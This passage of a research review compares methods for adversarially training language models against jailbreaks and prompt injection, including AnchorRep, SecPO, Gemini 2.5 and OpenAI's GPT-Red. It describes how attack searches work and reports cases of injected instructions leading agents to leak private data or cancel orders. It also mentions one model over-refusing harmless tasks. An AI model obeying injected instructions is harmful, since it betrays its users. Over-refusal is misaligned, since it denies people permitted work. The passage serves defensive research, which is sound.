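|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 2% | 0% | about 34% | 0% |
| Circuit breakers | 0% | 77.1% | 1.0% | 22.1% |
| RMU | 1.0% | 0.1% | 33.9% | 0.4% |
| RepBend | 1.0% | 0.1% | 1.9% | 10.0% |
| CRL | 0.1% | 28.4% | 1.8% | 33.6% |
| AnchorRep | 1.1% | 0% | 1.0% | 0% |

RMU made no difference on Mistral, which is the more informative test. It appears to protect Llama 3, but these attacks rarely worked on Llama 3 even without RMU, so a defence that did nothing would also have looked good there.

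Circuit breakers blocked the attacks on both models but garbled many answers to harmless prompts. Counting only refusals would have hidden this damage and made Llama 3 look better, because its refusal rate on the same prompts fell from 66% to 17%. The prompts were deliberately borderline, so the 77% figure overstates the damage to everyday use. On ordinary chat questions, the retrained Llama 3 scored 6.24 out of 10, compared with 6.44 before. The circuit breakers may have been triggered by harmless prompts that looked harmful.

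CRL did more general damage to Mistral. The model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options per question, fell from 57.8% to 25.5%, about the level of random guessing.

The trouble with circuit breakers may come from the training data. It can't come from the choice of model family, because the method's inventors used the same two models. *AnchorRep* trained all four earlier methods on a single dataset, WildGuardMix, instead of each method's own. In a separate experiment, it applied its own method to Mistral but replaced the usual borderline prompts with ones from WildGuardMix, and the share of garbled answers rose from 0% to 29%. The paper cites this as a reason to avoid those prompts in its own training, but the same dataset may have harmed the competing methods.

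The methods also received unequal amounts of tuning. The earlier methods mostly ran with their published settings, while AnchorRep's final version came after about 300 training runs and had separate settings for each model. Some of AnchorRep's advantage may come from this extra tuning.

Results can even differ between two models trained with the same method. The circuit-breaker version of Mistral that the method's inventors released garbled 83.1% of its answers to the borderline prompts, while the retrained version garbled 22.1%. A study that downloads a released model therefore tests one training run, and its results may not apply to the method in general.

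### AnchorRep's own method

AnchorRep is designed to stop attacks made on one model from working on another. It trains a model to represent harmful prompts differently from a second, frozen model, called the anchor. To compare the two, the researchers make a table for each model showing how similar its vectors are for every pair of prompts. If K₁ and K₂ are these tables after centring, which subtracts out their averages, the similarity score is

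$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\langle K_1, K_2 \rangle}{\lVert K_1 \rVert\, \lVert K_2 \rVert}$$

CKA stands for centred kernel alignment. It is 1 if the prompts have the same pattern of similarities in both models and close to 0 if the patterns are unrelated.

The full loss has five terms:

$$\gamma L_{\text{CKA}} + \alpha L_{\text{refusal}} + \beta L_{\text{stay}} + \varepsilon L_{\text{output}} + \delta L_{\text{text}}$$

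The first pushes the model away from the anchor, and the second moves the vectors for harmful prompts towards the model's own refusal direction. The third and fourth limit changes to the model's internal vectors and to its predictions, mainly on harmless prompts. The last, which not every model needed, trains the model directly on written refusals. Training used only 30 harmful prompts and no attacks, and took at most half an hour on one GPU.

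The researchers applied this to five models from four families, but retrained the earlier methods on only two of the models. The first column of the table below shows the ASR of the stored GCG attacks before and after training. These numbers come from a manual recount, so they differ slightly from those above. The other columns show the results of new searches against each model, first without the defence and then with it.

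| Model | Stored GCG attacks | New GCG search | New TAP search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 1.5% → 0.4% | 2% → 2% | 50% → 42% |
| Mistral 7B | 36.0% → 1.1% | 76% → 40% | 58% → 58% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2.9% → 0% | 86% → 54% | 70% → 56% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 1.1% → 1.0% | 42% → 10% | 14% → 12% |
| Phi-3 14B | 1.3% → 0% | 54% → 42% | 48% → 48% |

The claim that AnchorRep blocks transferred attacks on five models depends largely on Mistral, the only one where those attacks often worked. The stored attacks were also weak. Those made on undefended Vicuna succeeded on Vicuna itself only 5% of the time, while the new GCG search succeeded 86% of the time.

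New searches still often succeeded. Phi-3's ASR was 0% on the stored attacks but 42% against a new GCG search and 48% against TAP. An attacker who could change token vectors succeeded on 40 to 88% of requests, depending on the model. Nasr and colleagues found the same contrast between stored and adaptive attacks in most of the 12 defences they tested. AnchorRep was not meant to be a complete defence against such attackers, but a developer who releases a model's weights has to expect them.

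It is also unclear whether moving the model away from the anchor stops the attacks. Without the training term that does this, all the stored attacks on Mistral failed, but the refusal rate on harmless borderline prompts rose by 32 percentage points. The term seems to have reduced unnecessary refusals rather than strengthened the defence. In other experiments, an undefended copy of the model also worked as an anchor, even though it starts out identical to the model being trained.

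The idea behind the anchor came from a survey of 20 models. Within a family, GCG attacks transferred more successfully between models with more similar representations (rank correlation +0.91). Between families the correlation was −0.34, so attacks transferred slightly less well between more similar models. The researchers left one Mistral-based model out of this analysis because attacks transferred from it much better than to it. Including it lowers the within-family correlation to +0.78.

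Even this correlation may have little to do with similarity. The models in the Mistral group have almost identical representations, and attacks between every pair transferred at least 29% of the time on average. In the other two groups, every pair averaged below 20%. Pooling the groups would produce a strong correlation even if similarity made no difference within any of them. The target's weakness seems to matter more. GCG attacks from every source succeeded 60 to 82% of the time on NeuralChat, a Mistral-based model, and at most 1% of the time on Llama 3.

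The researchers trained five models, each with between 7 and 14 billion parameters. They estimate that four large GPUs would be enough to train a model with 70 billion, but they haven't tried it. They also leave open whether much larger models would need more than 30 harmful prompts.

### What needs adjusting for each model

Researchers can easily mistake the effects of a model's existing safety training for effects of the recipe. Mazeika and colleagues compared models with 7 to 70 billion parameters in six families. Attack success rates were stable within each family but varied widely between families, which they attributed to differences in training data and methods. A recipe that sharply lowers GCG's success rate on Mistral can't lower it much on Llama 3, where GCG seldom succeeds even without the recipe. A fair comparison between families therefore needs attacks that work on each undefended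 model, and a version of each model given ordinary refusal training without attacks.

The right layer may be easier to predict. Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, found a similar arrangement across six models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, from several families. Components in the early and middle layers respond to harmful words, and later ones turn that signal into a refusal. Strengthening these components without any training raised the average share of safe answers under GCG attacks from 43.2% to 69.7%. A shared arrangement would help explain why recipes that act on internal vectors can work on more than one family.

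*AnchorRep* worked best in all five models when it acted on the layer halfway through the network, but the effect of choosing a different layer varied by model. On Llama 3, moving it one layer earlier raised the ASR of GCG attacks made on that model from 1% to 21%, which is worse than no defence. On Phi-3, slightly earlier layers still blocked the attacks but garbled between a third and a half of the harmless answers. The choice of layer made little difference on Qwen1.5.

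The researchers trained only one model for each layer, so part of this may be chance. Two runs on Llama 3 with the same stated settings reduced refusals of harmless prompts by 7.7 and 27.5 percentage points.

Other settings also need tuning for each model. With the learning rate that suited most models, AnchorRep changed Mistral about four times as much as it changed the others and garbled 30 to 100% of its harmless answers. Cutting the learning rate to a quarter fixed this. CRL's default settings garbled every answer from Mistral, so the researchers switched to those in the original CRL paper.

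Post-training alone can change the best setting. Zephyr-7B and Mistral-7B come from the same pretrained model, but Xhonneux and colleagues allowed 50% larger shifts in the token vectors for Zephyr than for Mistral. A recipe with fixed settings might therefore fail on a model even when a little tuning would have made it work. This is a bigger problem at the frontier, because developers can do fewer trial runs with very large models.

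The chat format is easier to overlook. Chat models expect hidden markers at the start and end of each turn. Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that earlier evaluations had used these markers when testing safety but left them out when testing usefulness. With the markers in place, the R2D2 model often refused harmless requests. The researchers concluded that it had learned to react to the grammar of its harmful training examples, because it refused harmless requests written in the same style.

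The released circuit-breaker version of Llama 3 had a different formatting problem. In 75% of its answers on a chat benchmark, it failed to stop at the end of its turn and generated extra conversation turns. The judge, also a Llama 3 model, treated the extra length as thoroughness and scored it 7.20 out of 10, compared with 6.44 for the original model. *AnchorRep* traces the problem to a mismatch in the marker that ends a turn. The paper's retrained version used the standard marker and never generated extra turns.

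All of these experiments used language models that run the whole network for every token. They give no direct evidence about mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network, or about diffusion models, which generate text by refining many tokens at once. A recipe that acts on one layer might need new settings for a mixture-of-experts model, because changing a vector can also change which parts of the network run next. Models that reason at length before answering pose another problem. Their reasoning after the prompt can lead to or away from a refusal, and attacks on the prompt's vectors don't directly train that reasoning.

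## Can attacks generated against a small model be used to train a larger one?

Offline adversarial training, which reuses stored attacks, could spare developers from searching for new attacks on every large model. In the most direct test, researchers mostly at UC Berkeley generated prompt injections against a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and used them to train a Qwen model with 27 billion. The Qwen model became about as hard to attack as the Llama model, but the researchers also changed the loss function, so only part of the improvement came from the stored attacks.

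### Meta-SecAlign

They wanted to improve the training recipe in *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025), which assumes that an agent's software knows which text to trust. The software puts the user's request in one kind of message and outside material, such as a web page, in another. Training then teaches the model to use the outside material without obeying any instructions in it.

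Each training example starts with an ordinary request and accompanying text. The researchers insert a second, unrelated request at the start or end of the text. Before training begins, the model writes two answers. The preferred answer responds to the original request with the injection removed, and the rejected answer responds only to the injected request. For example, if a user asks for a summary of a report that contains a request for a poem, the summary is preferred and the poem is rejected. The injections are simple and are not optimised to fool the model.

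The model trains on 19,157 such pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO). Let x′ be the input with the injection, y₊ the preferred answer and y₋ the rejected one. The model's preference between them is

$$d(x') = \log p(y_+ \mid x') - \log p(y_- \mid x')$$

which is positive when the preferred answer is more likely. The DPO loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,d_\theta(x') - d_0(x')\,]\big)$$

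Here d_θ is the preference of the model being trained, and d₀ is the preference of a frozen copy of the original model. σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A larger β keeps the model closer to the original. The loss falls as the model favours the preferred answer more strongly than the original did.

Chen and colleagues released Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters trained in this way. Training the larger one took seven hours on eight GPUs. They also applied the recipe to models with 4 and 27 billion parameters and to a mixture-of-experts model with 109 billion. They tested static attacks with SEP, a benchmark that hides an unrelated instruction in each of about 9,000 inputs. On those three models and the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the attack success rate fell from above 96% to below 7%.

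The recipe therefore works across families, sizes and architectures when the attacks are static. Adaptive attacks succeeded much more often, especially against the larger Llama. Training lowered GCG's success rate from 87.0% to 20.7% on the 8-billion-parameter model, but only from 98.1% to 47.1% on the 70-billion-parameter model. Nasr and colleagues had shown that attackers can also succeed without the weights. In the later Berkeley study, three black-box adaptive attacks succeeded 85 to 95% of the time against Meta-SecAlign versions of both the 8-billion-parameter Llama and the 27-billion-parameter Qwen.

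### A different reference for the loss

*SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) attributes this failure to Meta-SecAlign's training injections, which are too weak, and its DPO loss, which measures progress from the wrong starting point.

DPO compares the model being trained with the original model on the injected input, where the original is insecure because it often obeys the injection. In theory, minimising the DPO loss is equivalent to maximising a reward for secure answers minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty makes sense in ordinary post-training, where it keeps a useful model from changing too much, but here it pulls the model back towards obeying injections.

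An ideal defended model would answer an injected input exactly as the original model answers the same input without the injection. Nobody has such a model, but its answers are available during training, because the researchers inserted the injections themselves and can take them out again. SecPO (Secure Preference Optimization) therefore gives the frozen copy the clean input x:

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,d_\theta(x') - d_0(x)\,]\big)$$

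As an invented example, suppose the original model's preference is 50 on the clean input and −30 with the injection, so the injection makes it favour the wrong answer. With β at 0.1, the value used in both papers, the loss is close to zero once the difference in brackets reaches 40. For that to happen, the trained model's preference on the injected input has to reach 10 under DPO and 90 under SecPO.

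For any single example, the DPO and SecPO losses push the weights in the same direction, but with different force. SecPO pushes harder on examples where the injection most changed the original model's preference. With the same simple injections on the 8-billion-parameter Llama, DPO lowered the log-probability of the rejected answers to about −400 and SecPO to about −700.

### Searching for stronger injections

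To fix the weak training data, Chen and colleagues adapted PAIR to write injections. The search runs for 30 rounds per training example. In each round, one of Google's Gemini models writes eight versions of the injection, and the Llama model, as trained so far, responds to all of them. A second Gemini model scores how closely each response follows the injection and suggests improvements. The highest-scoring of the 240 versions goes into training.

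This adds up to about 4.6 million attempts over 19,157 examples. The run took 18 hours on 16 GPUs, or 288 GPU hours, and needed paid access to the Gemini models. Training the larger Qwen model on the stored injections took seven hours on eight GPUs of the same type, or 56 GPU hours.

The best version of each injection goes into the training set whether or not it fooled the small Llama model. With the SecPO loss, the search rarely found an effective injection after the 30th training step. If each step covered one batch of 256 examples, the run had about 75 steps, so more than half of the stored injections date from after the model had begun resisting almost all of them. The set therefore consists of strong attempts, many of which probably failed against the Llama model.

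Only the text of the injections moved from Llama to Qwen. The preferred and rejected answers were Qwen's own, and an earlier experiment suggests that this matters. *Meta-SecAlign* compared training the 70-billion-parameter Llama on its own answers with training it on answers written by GPT-5. Static attacks on SEP succeeded 4.0% of the time after training on Llama's own answers and 36.2% after training on GPT-5's. The model trained on GPT-5's answers also completed only 57.7% of the user's tasks on an agent benchmark, compared with 84.5% for the other. Although GPT-5 is the stronger model, its answers were worse training data, apparently because Llama learned a new style from them as well as the intended lesson.

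Chen and colleagues also tried training with the attack on token vectors that Xhonneux and colleagues had used to defend against jailbreaks. They tested six versions with DPO on the 8-billion-parameter Llama, and none made the model more secure than training on simple injections did. One version cut the model's score on a general knowledge test from 46.5% to 25.9%. The security test used only static attacks much like the simple training injections, so the comparison favoured training on simple injections.

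### Separating the loss from the data

The main tests used three black-box attacks on 1,024 SEP examples. Two of them, a genetic search and TAP, use a language model to rewrite the injection up to 800 times, guided by the defended model's answers. The third, PISmith, trains a separate attacking model against each defended model and then gets ten attempts. An attack counts as successful only if the answer contains a telltale word and three judge models, each run three times, all classify the defended model as having followed the injection every time. Chen and colleagues checked 1,024 answers by hand and found no errors in these verdicts.

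In the table, the rows with simple injections and DPO are Meta-SecAlign.

| Model | Training injections | Loss | Genetic search | TAP | PISmith | Mean ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion | Simple | DPO | 89.1% | 84.6% | 95.1% | 89.6% |
| Llama, 8 billion | Optimised live | DPO | 29.2% | 31.9% | 23.5% | 28.2% |
| Llama, 8 billion | Optimised live | SecPO | 12.3% | 12.2% | 7.0% | 10.5% |
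| Qwen, 27 billion | Simple | DPO | 93.7% | 90.1% | 94.0% | 92.6% |
| Qwen, 27 billion | Stored, from Llama | DPO | 60.9% | 46.5% | 6.5% | 38.0% |
| Qwen, 27 billion | Stored, from Llama | SecPO | 13.3% | 12.5% | 1.8% | 9.2% |

The drop in Qwen's mean ASR from 92.6% to 9.2% came from two changes. Using the stored injections with the loss unchanged cut the ASR to 38.0%, and switching to the SecPO loss then cut it to 9.2%. The training didn't noticeably harm the model's general performance. Its average score on six tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions was 89.1%, compared with 88.9% for the original model.

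The stored attacks were therefore useful on their own, but it is less clear whether they were as useful as new ones. With DPO, the genetic search succeeded about twice as often against Qwen, which had trained on stored injections, as against Llama, which had trained on live ones. This would be expected if stored attacks fit a new model less well, but PISmith had a much lower ASR on Qwen than on Llama. The two models differ in too many ways for either comparison to measure what was lost by reusing the attacks. A fair test would train Qwen on injections optimised against Qwen itself, which Chen and colleagues didn't do.

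They also don't report how the SecPO loss performs with simple injections under these three attacks, so it is hard to know how much the stored injections add once the loss is better. GCG provides some evidence on the 8-billion-parameter Llama, where optimised injections with the SecPO loss lowered its success rate from 15.4% to 5.8%. But the success rate of another attack, which uses the model's token vectors, rose from 6.0% to 10.6%.

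A second recipe tests the stored data more cleanly. In *SecOPD* (Peng, Lian and colleagues, 2026), the model writes an answer to an injected input. A frozen copy of the original model then receives the clean input and scores every token of that answer. Tokens that are likely under the copy get a positive score, and tokens that only make sense as a response to the injection get a negative one. If an answer completes the user's task and then follows the injection, only the second part gets negative scores.

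Chen and colleagues used this recipe to train the same Qwen model twice, changing only the injections in the training data. One run used the usual simple injections, and the other used the injections from the Llama run.

| Attack on Qwen, 27 billion | Simple injections | Stored injections from Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic search, 800 attempts | 86.7% | 34.4% |
| PISmith, ten attempts | 9.0% | 0.4% |
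| DTaP, stored attacks on agents | 48.4% | 15.5% |

Since the model and the loss stayed the same, the improvement must come from the stored injections, apart from chance differences between training runs. The first column also shows why relying on one adaptive attack is risky. Peng and colleagues presented the 9.0% under PISmith as their main security result, but the genetic search, with far more attempts, succeeded against the same recipe on most of the examples.

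### From text tasks to agents

The training data contained no agent tasks, but the protection carried over to agents. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent handles tasks such as travel bookings and office email, Chen and colleagues ran the genetic search on 80 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal. It succeeded on 81.3% of them against the original Qwen, 78.8% against Meta-SecAlign and 8.8% against the SecPO version. The last figure represents seven successes, with a 95% interval of 3.6 to 17.2%. In all these tests, the software also repeated the user's request to the agent, which is itself a simple defence.

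DTaP is a larger set of stored attacks on agents in areas such as medicine, finance and customer service. Across 1,838 cases, the attack success rate was 50.8% for the original model, 45.9% for Meta-SecAlign and 7.6% for SecPO. In 75 of the 140 cases where attacks succeeded against SecPO, the agent also completed the user's task, which made those attacks easy to overlook.

An agent that ignored all outside text would be secure but useless. AgentDyn tests for this with tasks that require the agent to change its plan because of something it reads, such as replacing a purchase after finding poor reviews. The SecPO model and the original model each completed 71.7% of these tasks. On AgentDojo without attacks, the SecPO model completed 90.7% of tasks and the original completed 89.7%.

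Successful attacks also became more expensive on AgentDojo, where the average cost of a successful search rose from $5.92 against Meta-SecAlign to $34.90 against SecPO, although the second average comes from only seven attacks. The protection extended to instructions written on images, which were not part of the training. An adaptive attack using such images succeeded against Meta-SecAlign in 77 to 100% of cases, depending on the attacker's goal, but never succeeded against the SecPO model in up to 1,600 attempts per case.

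Chen and colleagues compare their Qwen model with GPT-5.5, a much larger closed model from OpenAI. The AgentDojo search succeeded against GPT-5.5 in nine of 80 cases (11.3%). The two models' results differ by only two cases, which can't establish which model is more secure. On DTaP, attacks succeeded 20.8% of the time against GPT-5.5 and 7.6% against Qwen, but the two models ran in different agent software. That software controls which tools a model can use, how outside text reaches it and whether the text carries a label that the model has learned to distrust. Qwen's software put everything an attacker could change in the message type that Qwen had trained on. Changing the software could therefore change either model's attack success rate.

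Claude Opus 5 had a lower ASR on DTaP (2.2%) than either model, but it completed only 58.2% of users' tasks while under attack, compared with 74.5% for Qwen. Chen and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 often refused harmless tasks on AgentDyn, so some of its security may come from over-refusal.

### Did the small model matter?

The experiment doesn't establish that Llama and Qwen share weaknesses, or that shared weaknesses make attacks on one good training for the other. A Gemini model wrote all the injections, and the judge picked the best ones based on how Llama responded. Gemini may simply be good at writing persuasive injections, in which case Qwen might have learned as much from versions picked at random from the same searches.

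Training Qwen on such random picks would show how much the feedback from Llama contributed. If it contributed little, developers wouldn't need to attack a small model. They could ask a capable model for varied injections and skip the millions of trial answers. If it contributed a lot, researchers could test whether feedback from an even smaller model also works. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen is only about three times as large as the Llama model, a much smaller gap than the one between Llama and a frontier model.

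Other conditions made the task easier. Chen and colleagues switched off Qwen's reasoning during SecPO training and testing. In the SecOPD experiment, they left reasoning on for the DTaP tests, where the stored injections still helped, but switched it off for both adaptive attacks. No result yet shows that stored injections protect a reasoning model against an adaptive attacker.

The untrusted text is also identified for the agent. In real use, a person may want an assistant to follow instructions in a colleague's email but not in an advertisement, even though both arrive in the same inbox. SecPO trains the model to ignore every instruction in untrusted text, so this training can't help the agent decide which instructions the user would want it to follow.

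That rule also makes injections easier to train against than jailbreaks. A model can resist an injection by checking where an instruction came from, without judging its content. In a jailbreak, the attacker writes the user's message, so the model has to recognise that the request is harmful. The SecPO loss also needs a clean version of each input that the original model answers safely. Removing an injection leaves an ordinary request, but a jailbreak without its disguise is still a harmful request, so the original model's answer is a good example only if the model refuses.

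### Other training data that models can share

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) introduced WildJailbreak, the largest public set of this kind for jailbreaks. The paper collected jailbreak tactics from real conversations with chatbots, then used the language models Mixtral and GPT-4 to combine them into new prompts and GPT-3.5 to write the answers. The set has 262,000 prompt-answer pairs, and developers can use it for any model because the prompts aren't optimised against the model being trained.

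The creators mixed 200,000 of these pairs with 300,000 general examples and trained Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

| Test | 7 billion, without WildJailbreak | 7 billion, with it | 13 billion, with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New jailbreaks made in the same way: ASR | 71.0% | 1.7% | 1.5% |
| Human-written jailbreaks from another source: ASR | 66.0% | 14.0% | 10.7% |
| Harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks: refused | 0.8% | 1.6% | 2.4% |

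The WildJailbreak data worked about equally well at both sizes. But the main comparison doesn't include a 13-billion-parameter model trained without it, so it doesn't show how much the data improved that model. The models at both sizes also came from the same family, and all the jailbreaks were static.

About half of WildJailbreak consists of harmless prompts, which were needed to prevent over-refusal. The 7-billion-parameter model refused 54.4% of the harmless prompts that resembled jailbreaks when it was trained only on the harmful half. A developer who stores only successful attacks against a small model and trains a larger one on them would risk the same over-refusal.

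OpenAI has developed training data for a broader skill, ranking instructions by who gave them. In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), the developer's instructions outrank the user's, and both outrank anything in retrieved text. When two instructions conflict, the model learns to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. SecPO's reference follows the same principle. A new model can reuse the conflicting instructions, but it has to generate its own answers to train on, because the right answer is defined as what that model would have said without the lower-ranked instruction.

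In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) released training tasks without fixed attacks. Each task contains a high-ranking instruction, an empty space for the attack and a short program that checks whether the model obeyed the instruction. During training, an attacking model fills the space by trying out messages on the current version of the model being trained. Developers of other models can reuse the tasks, but they have to generate the attacks again.

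Guo and colleagues used this material to train GPT-5-Mini, one of OpenAI's smaller closed models. They then paid people to break it, allowing unlimited attempts. The attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks before training and 11.7% after, even though they made more attempts per task against the trained model. The researchers did not train another copy on stored attacks, so their result doesn't show how much the live attacks added.

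Programs can also supply the answers. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) pairs two conflicting instructions for editing a text and runs a small program for each to produce the right and wrong answers. This method requires no attack search and no answers from the model being trained. However, the programs' answers may not match the model's own style, and such a mismatch did considerable harm in the *Meta-SecAlign* experiment with GPT-5's answers.

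A developer could also reuse the attacking model instead of the attacks it has already generated. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacking model that OpenAI trained through self-play and then used to make GPT-5.6 more robust. Such a model can generate new injections for each target, so the training data don't go out of date when the target changes.

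## What happens when frontier models are adversarially trained?

A frontier developer can attack its own largest model directly, so it doesn't have to rely on attacks found on a small one. Google DeepMind and OpenAI have both published accounts of doing this to protect against prompt injection. In each case, the newer model resisted old attacks far better than its predecessor. It is unclear how much adversarial training contributed, because the model versions each company compared also differed in many other ways.

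### How Google trained Gemini 2.5

Shi and colleagues tested an assistant that could read and act on a user's email or calendar. The conversation contained private information, such as the user's passport number. The attacker could write one email or calendar invitation, and succeeded if the assistant used a tool to send the private information where the attacker could read it. Because success required a specific tool call, nobody had to judge whether an answer was harmful.

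The attacker didn't know what was in the conversation, so a single injection had to work in many conversations. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of unseen test conversations in which the attacker's best injection worked. An ASR of 94.6% means that the same injection worked in nearly all of those conversations.

Google searched for injections in three ways. TAP uses only the model's outputs, while the actor-critic attack and beam search also use its output probabilities. In the actor-critic attack, one language model writes injections and another suggests improvements. Beam search adds random tokens to the injection, much as GCG does, but without gradients. Finding an effective injection against Gemini 2.0 cost less than $10.

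The same searches supplied the training data, which Google built in three steps:

1. Generate varied conversations involving many tools and many kinds of private information.
2. Run the three searches, then give the injections they find to a language model as examples, so that it writes many thousands more in different styles and settings.
3. For each successful injection, get a safe answer by adding a warning to the prompt that tells the model not to expose private information. Keep the answer only if the attack fails and a classifier finds that the model did what the user had asked.

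The third step keeps the safe answers close to what the model would normally write. Meta-SecAlign also did better when trained on answers like these than on GPT-5's answers. Google fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 on these examples and also trained it against prompt injections with reinforcement learning, which doesn't need stored answers.

To check that the model hadn't just learned to protect particular tools, Google included the email tool in training and left the calendar tool out. Google then ran new searches for attacks against Gemini 2.5.

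| Attack | Email, used in training: Gemini 2.0 → 2.5 | Calendar, left out of training: Gemini 2.0 → 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% → 53.6% | 100% → 94.6% |
| Actor-critic | 66.2% → 40.8% | 96.8% → 59.6% |
| Beam search | 74.8% → 4.2% | 98.6% → 0% |

Shi and colleagues report an average reduction in attack success of about 47%, which matches the average drop in percentage points across the six comparisons. But an attacker can choose the best method, and TAP still worked more than half the time on email and almost every time on the calendar. TAP's best injections also took fewer queries to find than against Gemini 2.0 (2,160 in both settings, compared with 2,700 and 4,320).

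TAP's results suggest that the training mainly protected the tool it covered. The other two attacks don't fit that explanation, because their success rates fell by more percentage points on the calendar than on email. The success rate of reused Gemini 2.0 injections also fell from 92% to 18% on 1,799 prompts involving five tools that the training had left out. So the training may well have taught the model something general about injections, but not enough to stop a new TAP search.

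The 0% for beam search may also overstate Gemini 2.5's robustness. When Google tested other defences on Gemini 2.0, new searches did worse than reused injections in 8 of 24 cases. Shi and colleagues suspect that some defended models give the search poor feedback while remaining vulnerable. This could also have happened with Gemini 2.5, so a better search might still find injections made of random tokens.

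### Why the Gemini comparison isn't a controlled test

Google changed the whole model between Gemini 2.0 and 2.5. Shi and colleagues think Gemini 2.5's greater capability probably explains why fluent attacks, especially TAP, remained so successful. They found that models are sometimes easier to attack when they follow instructions better, since an injection is also an instruction. If they are right, adversarial training achieved more than the table shows, because it also offset this extra vulnerability.

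Even without adversarial training, Gemini 2.5's ASR could not have been above 100%, so the training lowered it by at most 5.4 percentage points in the calendar test against TAP, apart from chance variation in the attack search. On email, the training could have lowered the ASR by up to 46.4 points.

For beam search, the table may instead overstate the effect of adversarial training, because other changes to Gemini could have made random tokens less disruptive. To find out, Google would have to post-train Gemini 2.5 twice from the same starting point, with and without the injection data, and run new searches against both versions, but it wouldn't have to repeat the pretraining.

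In the calendar test, a warning in the prompt worked better than adversarial training. When Google added the warning from the third step to Gemini 2.0's prompt, a new TAP search succeeded only 10.8% of the time. With the same warning, the adversarially trained Gemini 2.5 had an ASR of 6.2%. Google had trained Gemini 2.5 on answers written under this warning, which should have taught it to behave as if the warning were always there, but it mostly didn't when attacked with TAP in the calendar test. The warning isn't a complete solution, however, because people sometimes want an assistant to share private details with someone they trust.

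Google found no noticeable loss of general ability. The trained model's rating on LMArena, a public site where people compare models' answers, matched those of other leading models at the time. Academic studies have often found that adversarial training makes models less useful, but Shi and colleagues argue that a developer can avoid this with enough effort.

### OpenAI's trained attackers

OpenAI went further by training language models to attack its own systems. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker aimed at the agent in OpenAI's Atlas web browser. Before settling on an injection, the attacker can test it on a simulated copy of the agent and read the agent's private reasoning, which outsiders can't see. It found injections that led the agent through tens or even hundreds of harmful steps.

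OpenAI then trained a new version of the agent on the attacks that had worked and released it with stronger safeguards around the model. The announcement gives no success rates from before or after these changes, so it doesn't show how much either one helped. OpenAI expects that prompt injection, much like online scams, will probably never be fully solved.

OpenAI reported more results for its later attacker, GPT-Red, which it trained alongside a varied group of defending models. GPT-Red earned a reward when an attack worked, and the defenders earned one for resisting attacks and finishing the user's task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks. Liu and colleagues had used a similar contest to train models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, but in theirs a single model played both roles and the attacks were jailbreaks.

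The biggest difference is scale. *GPT-Red* describes the work as the largest documented safety training run for a language model, using about as much compute as some of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning runs. It reports that its attacker succeeded in 84% of scenarios in one test against GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for human testers. The attacker also tested injections on a simulation of an agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, then used them to make the real agent cut prices and cancel another customer's order.

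OpenAI has used GPT-Red or its predecessors to train every production model since GPT-5.3. An early version of GPT-Red discovered a class of attack that worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, which is Shi and colleagues' term for attacks in the user's own message. OpenAI reports no loss of general ability and no increase in over-refusal.

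A stronger set of injections succeeded more often, with about 3.8% still working against GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after about 18 tries. In practice, a model that ignores one injection will probably ignore a similar one, but an attacker can also learn from each failure.

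The 0.05% figure needs particular care because OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on injections from GPT-Red and then tested it with GPT-Red. The test was harder than repeating stored attacks, since it used new scenarios and GPT-Red adapts its approach to a model's responses. But GPT-Red had finished its own training before OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 to resist it. A stricter test would train a new attacker against GPT-5.6, as PISmith did for each model that Chen and colleagues tested. Google's experience with Gemini shows how different the result of such a test might be.

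Successive GPT models became more resistant as OpenAI trained stronger attackers. This pattern over several releases is better evidence than a single before-and-after comparison, but each release also differed in other ways.

### What outside testers found

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, compared the jailbreak resistance of four leading models in July 2026. The researchers collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, and tried 1,000 random combinations of them and another 500 put together by an experienced tester. The harmful requests covered cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons.

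A jailbreak counted as universal if the same combination worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of these areas. The table shows how many universal jailbreaks were found and the estimated cost of finding one by random search.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 expert combinations | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
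| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

The last two models could still have this weakness despite the zeros. There were more than 100 million possible combinations. If one in 1,000 worked, a random sample of 1,000 would miss them all about 37% of the time. The automatic judges also missed 23.6% of the successful answers in a sample that people had checked. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69%, which is below the threshold.

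More importantly, all the attacks were static. Timm and colleagues left out searches that adapt to the target, because running them on so many combinations would have cost too much. They note that adaptive searches can be especially effective against the most robust models, where static attacks stop making progress. The leaderboard is therefore more reliable evidence that a model is weak than that it is robust.

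It also shows that a newer version isn't always safer. With expert combinations, Grok 4.3 had ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons and Grok 4.5 had none, but Grok 4.5 had at least as many as Grok 4.3 in each of the other areas.

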